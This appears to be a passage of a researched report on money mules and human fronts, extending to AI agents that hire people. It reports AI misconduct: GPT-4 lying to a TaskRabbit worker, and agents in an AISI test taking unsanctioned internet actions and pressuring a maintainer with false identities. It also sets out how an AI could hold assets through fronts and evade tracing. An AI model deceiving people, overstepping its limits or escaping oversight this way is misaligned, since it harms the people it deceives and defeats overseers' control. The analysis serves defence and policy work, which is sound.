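British scam losses have shifted towards payments that the reimbursement rule doesn't cover. Frontier estimates that losses to scams using international payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. An international payment can go to a mule abroad, whose bank owes nothing under British rules. If the rule caused the whole increase, that increase would cancel about half of the £73 million reduction, though the two figures are based on different ways of dating scams. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule, and the estimate of total scams already includes most of them.

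In Singapore, more victims have been handing cash, gold and luxury watches to mules in person. These couriers don't need bank accounts, so account bans and better identity checks don't stop them. But they have to meet their victims, who may be able to identify them later.

Russian banks report different trends in the age of the mules they detect. Alfa-Bank told the news outlet RBC that it was detecting fewer mules under 18, while the number aged 18 to 22 was steady and made up a growing share. One of its managers said that criminals increasingly chose customers above a certain age because detection systems treated youth as a risk. Mail.ru's *ЦБ выявил трехкратное снижение дропперов среди подростков* (2026), which carries the RBC report, also quotes VTB, another bank, as saying that teenagers' share of the mules it detected had quadrupled.

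The central bank's figures suggest that adults didn't replace the missing teenagers. Subtracting minors from the estimated totals leaves about 444,000 adult accounts in the first half of 2025 and 260,000 a year later, a fall of about 40%. Unless banks became much worse at spotting adults, some of that fall was real.

There is less evidence for a reported shift to India. *Fraudsters shift to India-based mule accounts to move stolen money* relays a claim by BioCatch, which sells mule-detection software, that money stolen from Indian consumers used to go to accounts in Southeast Asia but increasingly goes to accounts in India. BioCatch attributes the change to crackdowns on scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. The article gives no figure for the increase, and BioCatch might also see more Indian mules if it had more Indian clients or better detection there. Even if the shift is real, it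 followed action against scam centres, so it is weak evidence about the effects of rules aimed at fronts.

### Customers wrongly shut out

A bank that must pay for its mules has a reason to close accounts when in doubt. Let *p* be the chance that a customer is a mule, *L* the loss the bank expects if it keeps a mule, and *V* the profit it expects from an honest customer. If the bank considers only its own money, it gains from closing the account when

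*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *V*.

Suppose *L* is £500 and *V* is £100. The bank then gains from closing any account with more than a one-in-six chance of belonging to a mule. Of the accounts closed just above that threshold, almost five in six belong to honest people. Complaints and regulators restrain banks, but the bank's calculation omits the customer's lost rent payment or wages.

Thailand's account freezes in 2025 show how tracing stolen money can affect honest people. In September, shopkeepers and online sellers complained that they had lost access to their accounts after receiving suspicious money. A seller who accepts payment from a mule receives stolen money in exchange for real goods, so a bank that follows the money from account to account will reach the seller. The Bank of Thailand moved towards holding only the disputed sum, which lets the customer use the rest of the money in the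 account.

Restrictions may also apply before a court ruling. In Singapore, they can apply to people still under investigation whom the authorities consider a risk, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police investigate 255 scammers and money mules in islandwide enforcement operation* (2026). In Russia, people can ask the central bank to remove them from its database, and 53% of requests come from customers under 25. The requests don't show how often people are listed wrongly, because some applicants are mules and some innocent people never apply. The Bank of Russia (2026) explains that since April 2026, the payer's bank has had to ask the payer whether they still consider the transfer fraudulent.

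Wrongful closures appear to be very rare, judging by one published figure. BioCatch says that National Australia Bank closed about 10,000 suspected mule profiles using BioCatch's software and later confirmed that only 70 belonged to genuine customers, who got their services back within 24 hours. BioCatch describes this as accuracy of more than 99%. It does not say how the bank found the 70 customers, but presumably most of them came forward.

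Many wrongly closed customers might not. Someone with another bank account may just use that one, and someone who has moved abroad may not notice for months. Others may not know that they can appeal, or may give up when the bank won't explain its decision. All of these people remain in the figures as correctly identified mules. If *s* is the share of wrongly closed customers whom the bank later confirms as genuine, then

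wrongful closures = 70 / *s*.

| Share later confirmed as genuine (*s*) | Wrongful closures | Correct closures, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 99.3% |
| 50% | 140 | 98.6% |
| 10% | 700 | 93% |
| 2% | 3,500 | 65% |

The claim of 99% accuracy therefore assumes that the bank eventually found nearly every mistake. BioCatch reports that about half of the accounts its software flagged at another large Australian bank were genuine. The two figures are compatible, since that bank's staff could still clear customers before closing any accounts, but the accuracy of closures then depends heavily on that review. A bank could estimate *s* by asking an independent team to re-examine a random sample of closed accounts, including those whose holders never complained.

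## AI agents that hire or deceive people

The controllers described so far have all been people. The best-known case of an AI system hiring somebody became public in March 2023 and took place during a test by ARC Evals, a research group now called METR. OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

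### How much help GPT-4 had

ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* explains that the prompt told GPT-4 to hire a person and what to hire them for, so the idea was not the model's own. The prompt also supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name, a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it. A researcher operated the web browser, carrying out the commands GPT-4 wrote and describing the results in text. At one point GPT-4 proposed handing the puzzle to another copy of itself, and the researcher replaced this with the suggestion that the worker could solve it.

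GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. Just before telling it, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The attempt failed because the puzzle expired before GPT-4 could submit the worker's answer, and the researcher ended the test there.

ARC Evals gave this help deliberately, to explore abilities slightly beyond those of the models of the time, and stopped helping stuck models in its later tests. The episode shows that a 2023 model could write a workable job advert and deceive a worker without instructions to lie, but not that it would have looked for a human helper unprompted. The researchers had also provided an account and a payment card, which GPT-4 could not have obtained in its own name and which a front would normally provide.

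### RentAHuman

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, often with little supervision. Agents can now hire people without a researcher operating the browser for them. They can do this on RentAHuman, a website that Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched in early February 2026.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 came from only 28 accounts through programmatic channels, which let software post without using the web page.

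A programmatic post doesn't have to come from an autonomous AI. A person can write a listing and have a script upload it, or tell an agent exactly what to post. About 42% of the programmatic listings appeared within a minute of the previous one, compared with 17% of those posted through the web page. This is good evidence that software did much of the posting, but it doesn't show who decided to hire. A program can also use a web browser, so some of the other 204 listings may have come from software too.

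Workers could not tell who was employing them. The site's data labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that were posted programmatically.

Eight listings sought help with account fraud. Four sought an identity proxy, someone to appear under another person's professional identity, much as Americans have done for North Korean remote workers. Mehta and Deshkumar cite listings of both kinds as evidence that people use the site as a tool. Their evidence that agents pursued aims their users had not approved is only suggestive, and they could not rule out that a person was behind those posts. Twelve listings from the site's first two weeks are too few to show how common such requests are.

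Median pay across all listings was $25 per worker, but requesters had filled only 295 of the 12,049 places offered, about 2.4%. One of the paper's tables instead gives a rate of 0.8%. The paper also gives two conflicting totals for applications, about 30,000 and 51,000. Even the lower total means roughly a hundred applications for each place filled. Of the 37 listings that requesters had closed as completed, 35 recorded no worker.

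People who tried the site had similar experiences. An Ars Technica reporter earned nothing in two days (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). One of the two researchers did a small task as part of an application, but the requester neither accepted the application nor paid. The platform says more than 776,000 people have signed up, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer. But the lawyer signed up mostly out of curiosity, and many others may have done the same.

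He also found that the site pays through ordinary cards and bank transfers, so both the workers and whoever funds the agent usually need a bank account. A few listings were priced in cryptocurrency, which may avoid this requirement.

Mehta and Deshkumar tested whether simple filters could catch abusive listings. Their seven rules, such as keyword searches, flagged 51 abusive listings and only one harmless one. However, they wrote the rules after reading and labelling the same 303 listings, so the filters would probably do worse on new ones. The paper's categories of abuse add up to only 35 listings, so it is unclear what the others were.

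### Agents that went beyond their instructions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has reported that agents deceived people without anyone suggesting it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a cybersecurity test in July 2026 took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent used false identities to press the maintainer of a software project to approve harmful code, but the maintainer refused.

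AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the conditions differed from those of public use. The agents had no instructions either to deceive people or to avoid doing so. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the task couldn't be solved within the rules. That fault can't fully explain the rule-breaking, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

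The 19 actions came from 10 of the 122 runs. Nine were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

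It is also unclear whether the model was treating the people as real or as part of an exercise, according to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes on his weblog. AISI found no real-world harm and intends to have METR review the incident independently. For now, the public account is based on AISI's own investigation, and the institute declined interview requests from Scientific American.

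The agent's false identities were made-up accounts with no real people behind them. Such accounts were enough to post messages on a software site, but a bank would have asked for an identity document and often a face check. The agent wanted a single approval from the maintainer, not an account or asset in the maintainer's name, so the maintainer was not a front either. But like an unwitting mule, the maintainer had legitimate access that a stranger pressed them to use.

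### How persuasive AI systems are

One refusal is weak evidence of how well AI systems persuade people in general. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The preprint first appeared in June 2026, and the researchers later added a follow-up.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Most groups could win prizes of up to £1,000.

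| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI systems in their own experiment, so its two figures don't add up to the same total as those in the other rows.

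AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

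In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The 95% confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio of about three to one is uncertain.

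Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether AI could recruit anyone for a crime. Giving away part of a free £1 is very different from lending a bank account, and the participants had volunteered for paid conversations with strangers. Most mules in the Home Office survey, by contrast, said the request had come from a friend, partner or relative.

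The result under the speed limit is more relevant to recruitment than the headline result. An AI system posing as a person would have to write at a human pace, so it would probably lose its lead over the best human persuaders. But it might still match elite debaters, who are far more persuasive than a typical recruiter needs to be, and it could hold many conversations at once. The fading of its persuasive effect matters less if the recruiter needs a single quick transfer than if it needs a straw owner to stay loyal for years.

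### Who is liable when software does the hiring

Someone who uses another person to commit a crime can be guilty even if the person used knows nothing about it. English law calls the unknowing helper an innocent agent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) gives the example of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, but not his wife, who did not know about the poison.

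Krook asks what happens when an AI agent takes Saunders's place. Suppose a user tells an agent to make a lot of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people who each see only a harmless part of it. The people it hires lack criminal intent. The agent can't be guilty because the law does not recognise it as a person or as having a mind. The user did not intend a crime, and the developer did not foresee one. Krook concludes that nobody may be liable, and calls this a responsibility gap.

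He assesses the liability of the user, the agent, the developer and the helper in each of five scenarios. Of these 20 combinations, he finds that one party is clearly liable, ten are possibly liable and nine are not liable. This count overstates the gap, because five of the 20 are the agent, which can never be guilty under current law, and a crime goes unpunished only if the user, developer and helper all escape liability too.

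Existing law covers many of the likelier cases. A user who tells an agent to commit a crime is liable, even if the agent hires somebody else to carry it out. Several of Krook's real examples involve criminals directing AI in this way, including hackers who used Anthropic's Claude against about thirty targets in 2025. A helper who knows about the crime is also liable, and one who deliberately avoids finding out may be. The standard is lower for people who handle money, because Britain's main money-laundering offences require only that they suspect the money comes from crime. A mule who knows or suspects this can therefore be guilty whether the instructions come from a person or a program.

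Developers are harder to hold liable. Krook thinks a company could be negligent if it foresaw that its product would commit a crime and built in no safeguards, but the common law is reluctant to punish a failure to act.

The gap may be wider than Krook suggests when an agent commits a more serious crime than its user intended. Krook relies on *Chan Wing-siu*, a ruling from the 1980s, to say that the user's liability depends on whether the user foresaw the greater crime as a possibility. But the UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer intent.

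If the AI agent's user is anonymous, the hired person may be the only human police can identify. Krook warns that police would then have a strong incentive to hold that person responsible. Something similar already happens with money mules.

Krook proposes making users and helpers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent or negligence. For users, he compares this to the Animals Act 1971, which can make the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for harm without fault. The comparison is less convincing for helpers because, while users choose to run an agent, workers on RentAHuman could not tell whether they were working for one.

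Krook also raises the possibility of a duty of reasonable care, under which a helper who accepted a huge transfer on an agent's instructions without checking it would be negligent. This seems fairer, because a large unexplained payment is a warning sign whoever sends it.

### No documented case of an AI system keeping assets through fronts

Mehta and Deshkumar, AISI, Krook and JURIST report no case of an AI system that, on its own initiative, kept money, a company or property in the name of a person who followed its instructions. Krook's pyramid scheme is hypothetical. His closest real example is an Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency during training without being asked. Neither that kind of mining nor a cryptocurrency wallet that an agent controls directly, which Krook also mentions, requires a front.

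It would be harder for an AI agent to hold a company without a human front. In 1986, according to JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that replaces its staff with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back its own shares until it has no owner. In Britain such a company would still need a human director on the register, who would be a straw director if he only did what the computers decided.

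The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none exists. A front who took instructions by text from an AI system would look like any other front to a bank, and police seldom find out who was giving the orders. But an agent leaves traces on the computers that run it. AISI discovered its agents' behaviour when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

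## What mule detection rates imply for an AI behind human fronts

The record of human fronts suggests an argument about AI systems:

1. A front passes an identity check whoever controls the account.
2. Banks find many fronts late.
3. Investigators seldom get from a front to the controller.
4. An AI system could recruit fronts as human criminals do.
5. Identity checks are therefore a weak barrier to an AI system that tries to acquire assets.

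The first premise is well supported. The second and third rely on figures that measure something else, and the fourth is plausible but mostly untested. Even if all four are true, the conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because acquiring assets through fronts could be much easier for an AI system than keeping them.

### Published arguments on both sides

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considers AI agents that escape human control, earn money, buy computing power and use it to run more copies of themselves. It found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses a different danger, from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An agent that misused its developer's computers would not need a bank account, so fronts matter mainly for agents that have to pay for their own computing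 power.

Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* is the closest published statement of the argument about fronts. An "untethered" agent is one whose actions nobody can usefully trace to a legally accountable person or organisation. Pearson asks whether such agents would behave better if they had to hold capital that a court could seize. One difficulty is that an agent could pay a person to open an account and serve as a "legal and financial shield". The person would probably have little money, so victims who sued would recover little, and the person would have nobody to sue in turn. Pearson concludes that any law that treats agents and people differently will be hard to enforce, because each can act for the other.

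*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a blockchain system for agents to trade on. It acknowledges the related risk that an agent with money could hire people to do things its own safety filters prevent it from doing, or bribe them to bypass security controls.

In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton (2025) is more optimistic about financial controls. He argues that most payments pass through a few institutions that can see and block them, so withdrawing access could work like an off-switch. Even imperfect restrictions could limit what an AI system can do. He thinks cryptocurrency only partly avoids these controls, because most hiring and buying still involves ordinary money. He suggests registering the wallets that agents control and capping what they can spend. But an account in a front's name would not be on the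 register, and the bank would treat it as a person's.

The same difficulty affects the "A-corp" proposed in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a company that AI systems run and identifiable humans own. An A-corp would sign each legal act with a digital certificate so that victims could find its owner. An AI system without an A-corp would be "effectively unbanked" and would struggle to buy computing power, since sellers would prefer customers they could hold to a contract. But sellers could also hold a human front to a contract, and an A-corp's registered owner could be a straw owner. Arbel and colleagues expect some evasion, and they want registration to be compulsory because some buyers and sellers would rather not know whom they are dealing with.

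Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AI systems should have the right to make contracts, hold property and bring legal claims, because this would make conflict with humans less likely. An AI system with those rights would have less need for a front, though one with unlawful aims might still want to hide its identity, as human criminals do.

### How well the premises hold up

A front passes the check because the check examines the front's own identity, so the first premise doesn't depend on how capable the AI system is. Capability matters more if the AI system tries to pass the check under an invented name. AISI's *RepliBench* tested this in one of its 20 evaluations of skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Models had to fool a simple KYC system with a selfie and a matching photograph of a fake identity card. They failed completely, and AISI concluded that they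 would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system "without human enablers".

AISI expected models to improve at this task, because better image generators came out soon after the test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later gave results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. These figures combine many tasks, so they don't show how well the models forged documents. AISI still thought models were unlikely to copy themselves successfully in real conditions, but the models it tested are now more than a year old.

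ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering specialists, also expects impersonation. In its example, an AI agent told to design the most appealing shoe decides to test the design by selling it, then impersonates people to set up a company and open bank accounts. Better deepfake detection would help against that agent, but could also push it towards using real people as fronts.

The second premise, that banks find many fronts late, is true of some fronts. But the often-repeated figure of eight months does not show how long a front stays usable, and nobody has published a figure that does.

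Evidence for the third premise is indirect, because nobody publishes a tracing rate either. Arrests are far rarer than closures, but that is partly because police have time to pursue so few cases. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about harmful AI agents. Investigators can trace an individual incident by combining platform records, server logs, payment trails and legal orders, but they can't do this for every incident because each one needs its own investigation across several organisations. They might make that effort for an AI system with substantial assets, as they did for the Romanian invoice fraudsters.

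AI agents can already advertise for workers, and language models can persuade people in text. Mehta and Deshkumar found five RentAHuman listings, posted through programmatic channels, that asked people to register on cryptocurrency and financial platforms and complete the identity checks. The listings used referral links and offered payment in crypto tokens, a pattern the researchers associate with fraud. The listings don't show that the poster would control the accounts afterwards, or that an AI system posted them on its own initiative.

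Human recruiters also have an advantage over these listings because mules often already know the person who asks them. An AI system would have to win over strangers, build friendships online or pay a human recruiter, who could also steal from it or report it.

### Closed, traced and recognised

From an investigator's side, exposing an AI system behind a front takes three steps, each with its own probability:

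- *c*, the chance that a bank closes the front's account in a given period
- *t*, the chance that a closure leads investigators to the controller
- *s*, the chance that investigators who reach the controller recognise it as software.

Mule statistics are imperfect evidence about *c* and give no value for *t*. *s* has never been observed, because there is no documented case of an AI system keeping assets through fronts. The chance that one closure exposes an AI controller is *t* × *s*. If *t* were 1% and *s* were 10%, one closure in a thousand would expose the controller.

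Investigators expect a person, so they might not recognise that the controller is software. If the only trace of the controller is a series of text messages from an unreachable account, the obvious explanation is a criminal abroad. A trail that ended at a rented server with an agent running on it would show that the controller was software. A cloud company could also stop the agent without knowing what it was, by suspending the server over an unpaid bill, but then nobody would look for other copies.

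A victim can also recognize an attack before anyone traces its source. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an autonomous attack in July 2026, but could not tell whose agents were responsible. OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own evaluations, but had no quick way to match its records to a victim's report. According to Chocron and colleagues, the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

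One proposal is to connect the two kinds of evidence with a *canary*, a distinctive signal placed in something the agent will read. An authorised investigator might put an unusual reference code in a support message, note the time, and ask the company that hosts the model to search its logs for that code. A match identifies the customer account behind the agent. If the operator's software rewrites incoming messages, the investigator can instead use a combination of topic and tone as the signal, because removing that combination would also remove information the agent needs for its task.

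Police could try this with a cooperating mule, who would send the controller a message containing the code. A match would show that a hosted model had processed the message. But a human controller who uses a chatbot to write to his mules would produce the same match, so police would still need to establish who was making the decisions. The customer account might also be in another front's name. The method doesn't cover models that operators run on their own hardware.

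### A hundred fronts over a year

Suppose an AI system controls 100 fronts that last eight months on average, and it replaces each one that a bank closes. Investigators then have

100 × 12 / 8 = 150

closures to work from in a year. If each closure independently has a chance *t* of leading to the controller, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − *t*)¹⁵⁰.

All of these inputs are assumptions. The eight-month value comes from a figure that measures something else, and the values of *t* serve only to show how much the answer depends on them. The table also gives results for shorter and longer lives.

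| Average life of a front | Closures in a year | No trace if *t* = 0.1% | No trace if *t* = 1% | No trace if *t* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 600 | 55% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| 8 months | 150 | 86% | 22% | 0.05% |
| 24 months | 50 | 95% | 61% | 8% |

With fronts that last eight months on average, the AI system would very probably go untraced for the year if *t* were 0.1%, but would almost certainly be traced if *t* were 5%. A bank's figures for mules detected, accounts closed and money stopped could be the same in both cases.

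Doubling the number of closures has roughly the same effect as doubling *t*, but *t* is much more uncertain. A front's average life is probably between days and a couple of years, and banks could measure it better from their own records. Nobody has comparable records for *t*, and the difference between 0.1% and 5% is a factor of fifty. Faster detection helps less when tracing is poor. If *t* is 0.1%, closing fronts after two months instead of eight lowers the chance of a year without a trace only from 86% to 55%.

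An AI system that needed its assets for three years would face 450 closures. With *t* at 1%, the chance that none led to a trace would fall from 22% after one year to about 1% after three. If investigators recognised only one traced controller in ten as software, the chance that nobody recognised the system would be 86% after one year and 64% after three.

### Why the closures are not independent

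The formula treats each closure as independent of earlier ones, but investigators keep the evidence from all of them. Two accounts may pay the same third account by coincidence, but if thirty do, investigators have a lead.

Suppose the first closure has a 0.01% chance of being traced, the second 0.02%, and so on up to 1.5% for the 150th. The chance that none of the 150 is traced during the year is then 32%. Someone who studied only isolated closures would assume 0.01% for all 150 and calculate that chance as 98.5%.

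This effect depends on someone seeing the closures together. If the same 150 closures were spread evenly over 30 banks that shared no evidence, each bank would have evidence from only five, and the chance of no trace would be 96%. In this example, sharing evidence matters far more than closing each account a little sooner.

Dependence can also work in the controller's favour. The chance of tracing may be high or low for all of a controller's fronts at once, because they share its way of operating. Suppose *t*, the chance that a closure leads to a trace, is equally likely to be 0.1% for all 150 closures or 5% for all of them. The chance of no trace is then about 43%, the average of 86% and nearly zero. Using the average *t* of 2.55% for every closure would give only 2%.

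Copies of one AI model could strengthen both effects. They may word their messages alike, choose similar recruits and repeat the same mistakes, which would help investigators link the fronts. But whatever kept investigators from tracing one copy might also keep them from tracing the others. Similar wording is weak evidence by itself, because many ordinary people use the same models to write.

### What an AI controller would do differently

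An AI system that sold working software through a human front would have no scam victims to alert the bank. North Korean IT workers kept similar arrangements going for years. If most mule cases start with a complaint, which is an assumption, detection figures based on those cases would overstate how quickly banks would find this front. But the earnings would still appear in tax records under the front's name, and a front who owes tax on someone else's income has a reason to object.

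Human controllers often spend their money on houses, cars and jewellery, which investigators can find. An AI system would have to pay for computing power to run more copies of itself. Pearson suggests making sellers of computing power check agents' credentials, which could work while a few firms own most of the hardware. Smaller sellers abroad and privately owned hardware would weaken this control.

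A front could pass the identity check of a company selling computing power, as it could a bank's, but the seller can also see how much a customer buys and sometimes what kind of work the machines are doing. A small cleaning company that rents hundreds of AI chips around the clock would be hard to explain. If a few sellers supply most of the market, they could also compare such customers with one another. This monitoring helps most against an AI system that wants to run thousands of copies, since a handful might cost no more than an ordinary business spends. Nobody has established how large the purchases would have to be before sellers noticed them.

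Mule accounts that empty within hours are a poor guide to accounts that hold money for a long time. An AI system that only needed to pass money on might manage with accounts that empty quickly. But a company, a building or a reserve for future computing costs has to stay in somebody's name, and that person can keep it or report the arrangement.

If a front takes the money, a human controller can turn up at the front's door. He can also choose a front from his own family to begin with. An AI system could send threats, but it would have to hire someone to carry them out in person. It also can't sue, though a human controller would often rather not go to court either. A company controlled by the AI system could bring a claim, but only through its director, who may be the person who took the money.

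An AI system controlling fronts may differ most from a human controller in the records it leaves. If it uses a model hosted by a developer or cloud company, every instruction it writes to a front passes through that company's systems. A human controller's decisions leave no such central record. Investigators would still need to know which company to ask, and the company would need to have kept its logs.

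### Paid fronts and deceived fronts

A paid front knows that the account is serving somebody else. Let *w* be the monthly pay, *T* the number of months the front expects the arrangement to last, and *B* the balance in the account. If the front cares only about money, and neither the AI system nor the law can punish theft, it pays to take the balance when

*B* > *w* × *T*.

A front who earns €200 a month and expects the work to last eight months expects €1,600 in total, so stealing anything worth more than that would be profitable. A hundred such fronts could together hold at most €160,000 before stealing became worthwhile, and the AI system would expect to pay them the same amount in wages over the eight months. To leave a €500,000 house with one front, the system would have to make the front expect at least €500,000 in future pay.

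The limit is not strict, because some real fronts are honest towards whoever pays them and others fear prosecution. Human controllers can raise it through threats and family ties, which would be harder for an AI system to use. The limit also applies only to money that stays in the account, so it is a poor guide to how much could pass through.

Deceived fronts might be less likely to steal, because they believe the money belongs to an employer or friend. But they cooperate only as long as they believe the story. If a front had a 10% chance each month of realizing that something was wrong (again an assumption), 43% would still believe it after eight months and about 2% after three years. Deceived fronts would therefore be much more useful for a few quick transfers than for holding a company.

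Deceived and paid fronts would also help investigators in different ways. A deceived front has less reason to lie and may hand over every message, but may know the controller only as a manager with an invented name. A paid front who has worked with the controller for years could know more, but has a reason to hide it. So *t* could differ between the two groups even if banks closed their accounts equally fast.

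Some fronts would belong to both groups, such as a person who knowingly rents out an account but believes the client is a human freelancer abroad. No study has tested whether people willing to rent an account to a stranger would refuse if they knew the stranger was an AI system.

### Safeguards after the identity check

Police and banks could measure how often tracing succeeds by taking a random sample of 300 closed mule accounts and following each one as far as the law allows. If *t* were 5%, they should find about 15 controllers, and if it were 1%, about three. If they found none, *t* would probably be below 1%, because a true value of 1% would produce no controllers in only 5% of such samples. The result would show what a thorough investigation can achieve, not how often ordinary closures lead to a controller. Investigators could also record whether each front had ever met the controller,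 and use the canary method where nobody had.

Fronts are best placed to report a controller. Banks make such reports less likely when they close an account without explanation, as Harry's bank did. A promise of leniency could encourage paid fronts to come forward, which would make them less dependable for any controller. A cash reward might also work, but some people might become fronts to claim it.

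Other safeguards apply to the agent's own spending. *The Agent Economy* suggests allowing an agent to buy computing power but not human labour, logging all its transactions, and requiring several independent parties to approve large ones. The restriction on labour would directly prevent an agent from paying fronts, but it would still allow the purchases an agent needs to copy itself. Denton also proposes powers to cut off an agent's payments in high-risk situations.

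These spending controls have to work before the agent recruits its first front, because afterward its purchases can come from an account that a bank has correctly verified as belonging to a person. The agent's developer may have the best chance to intervene during recruitment, when the agent's messages to the front pass through the developer's systems and no bank yet has an account to examine.
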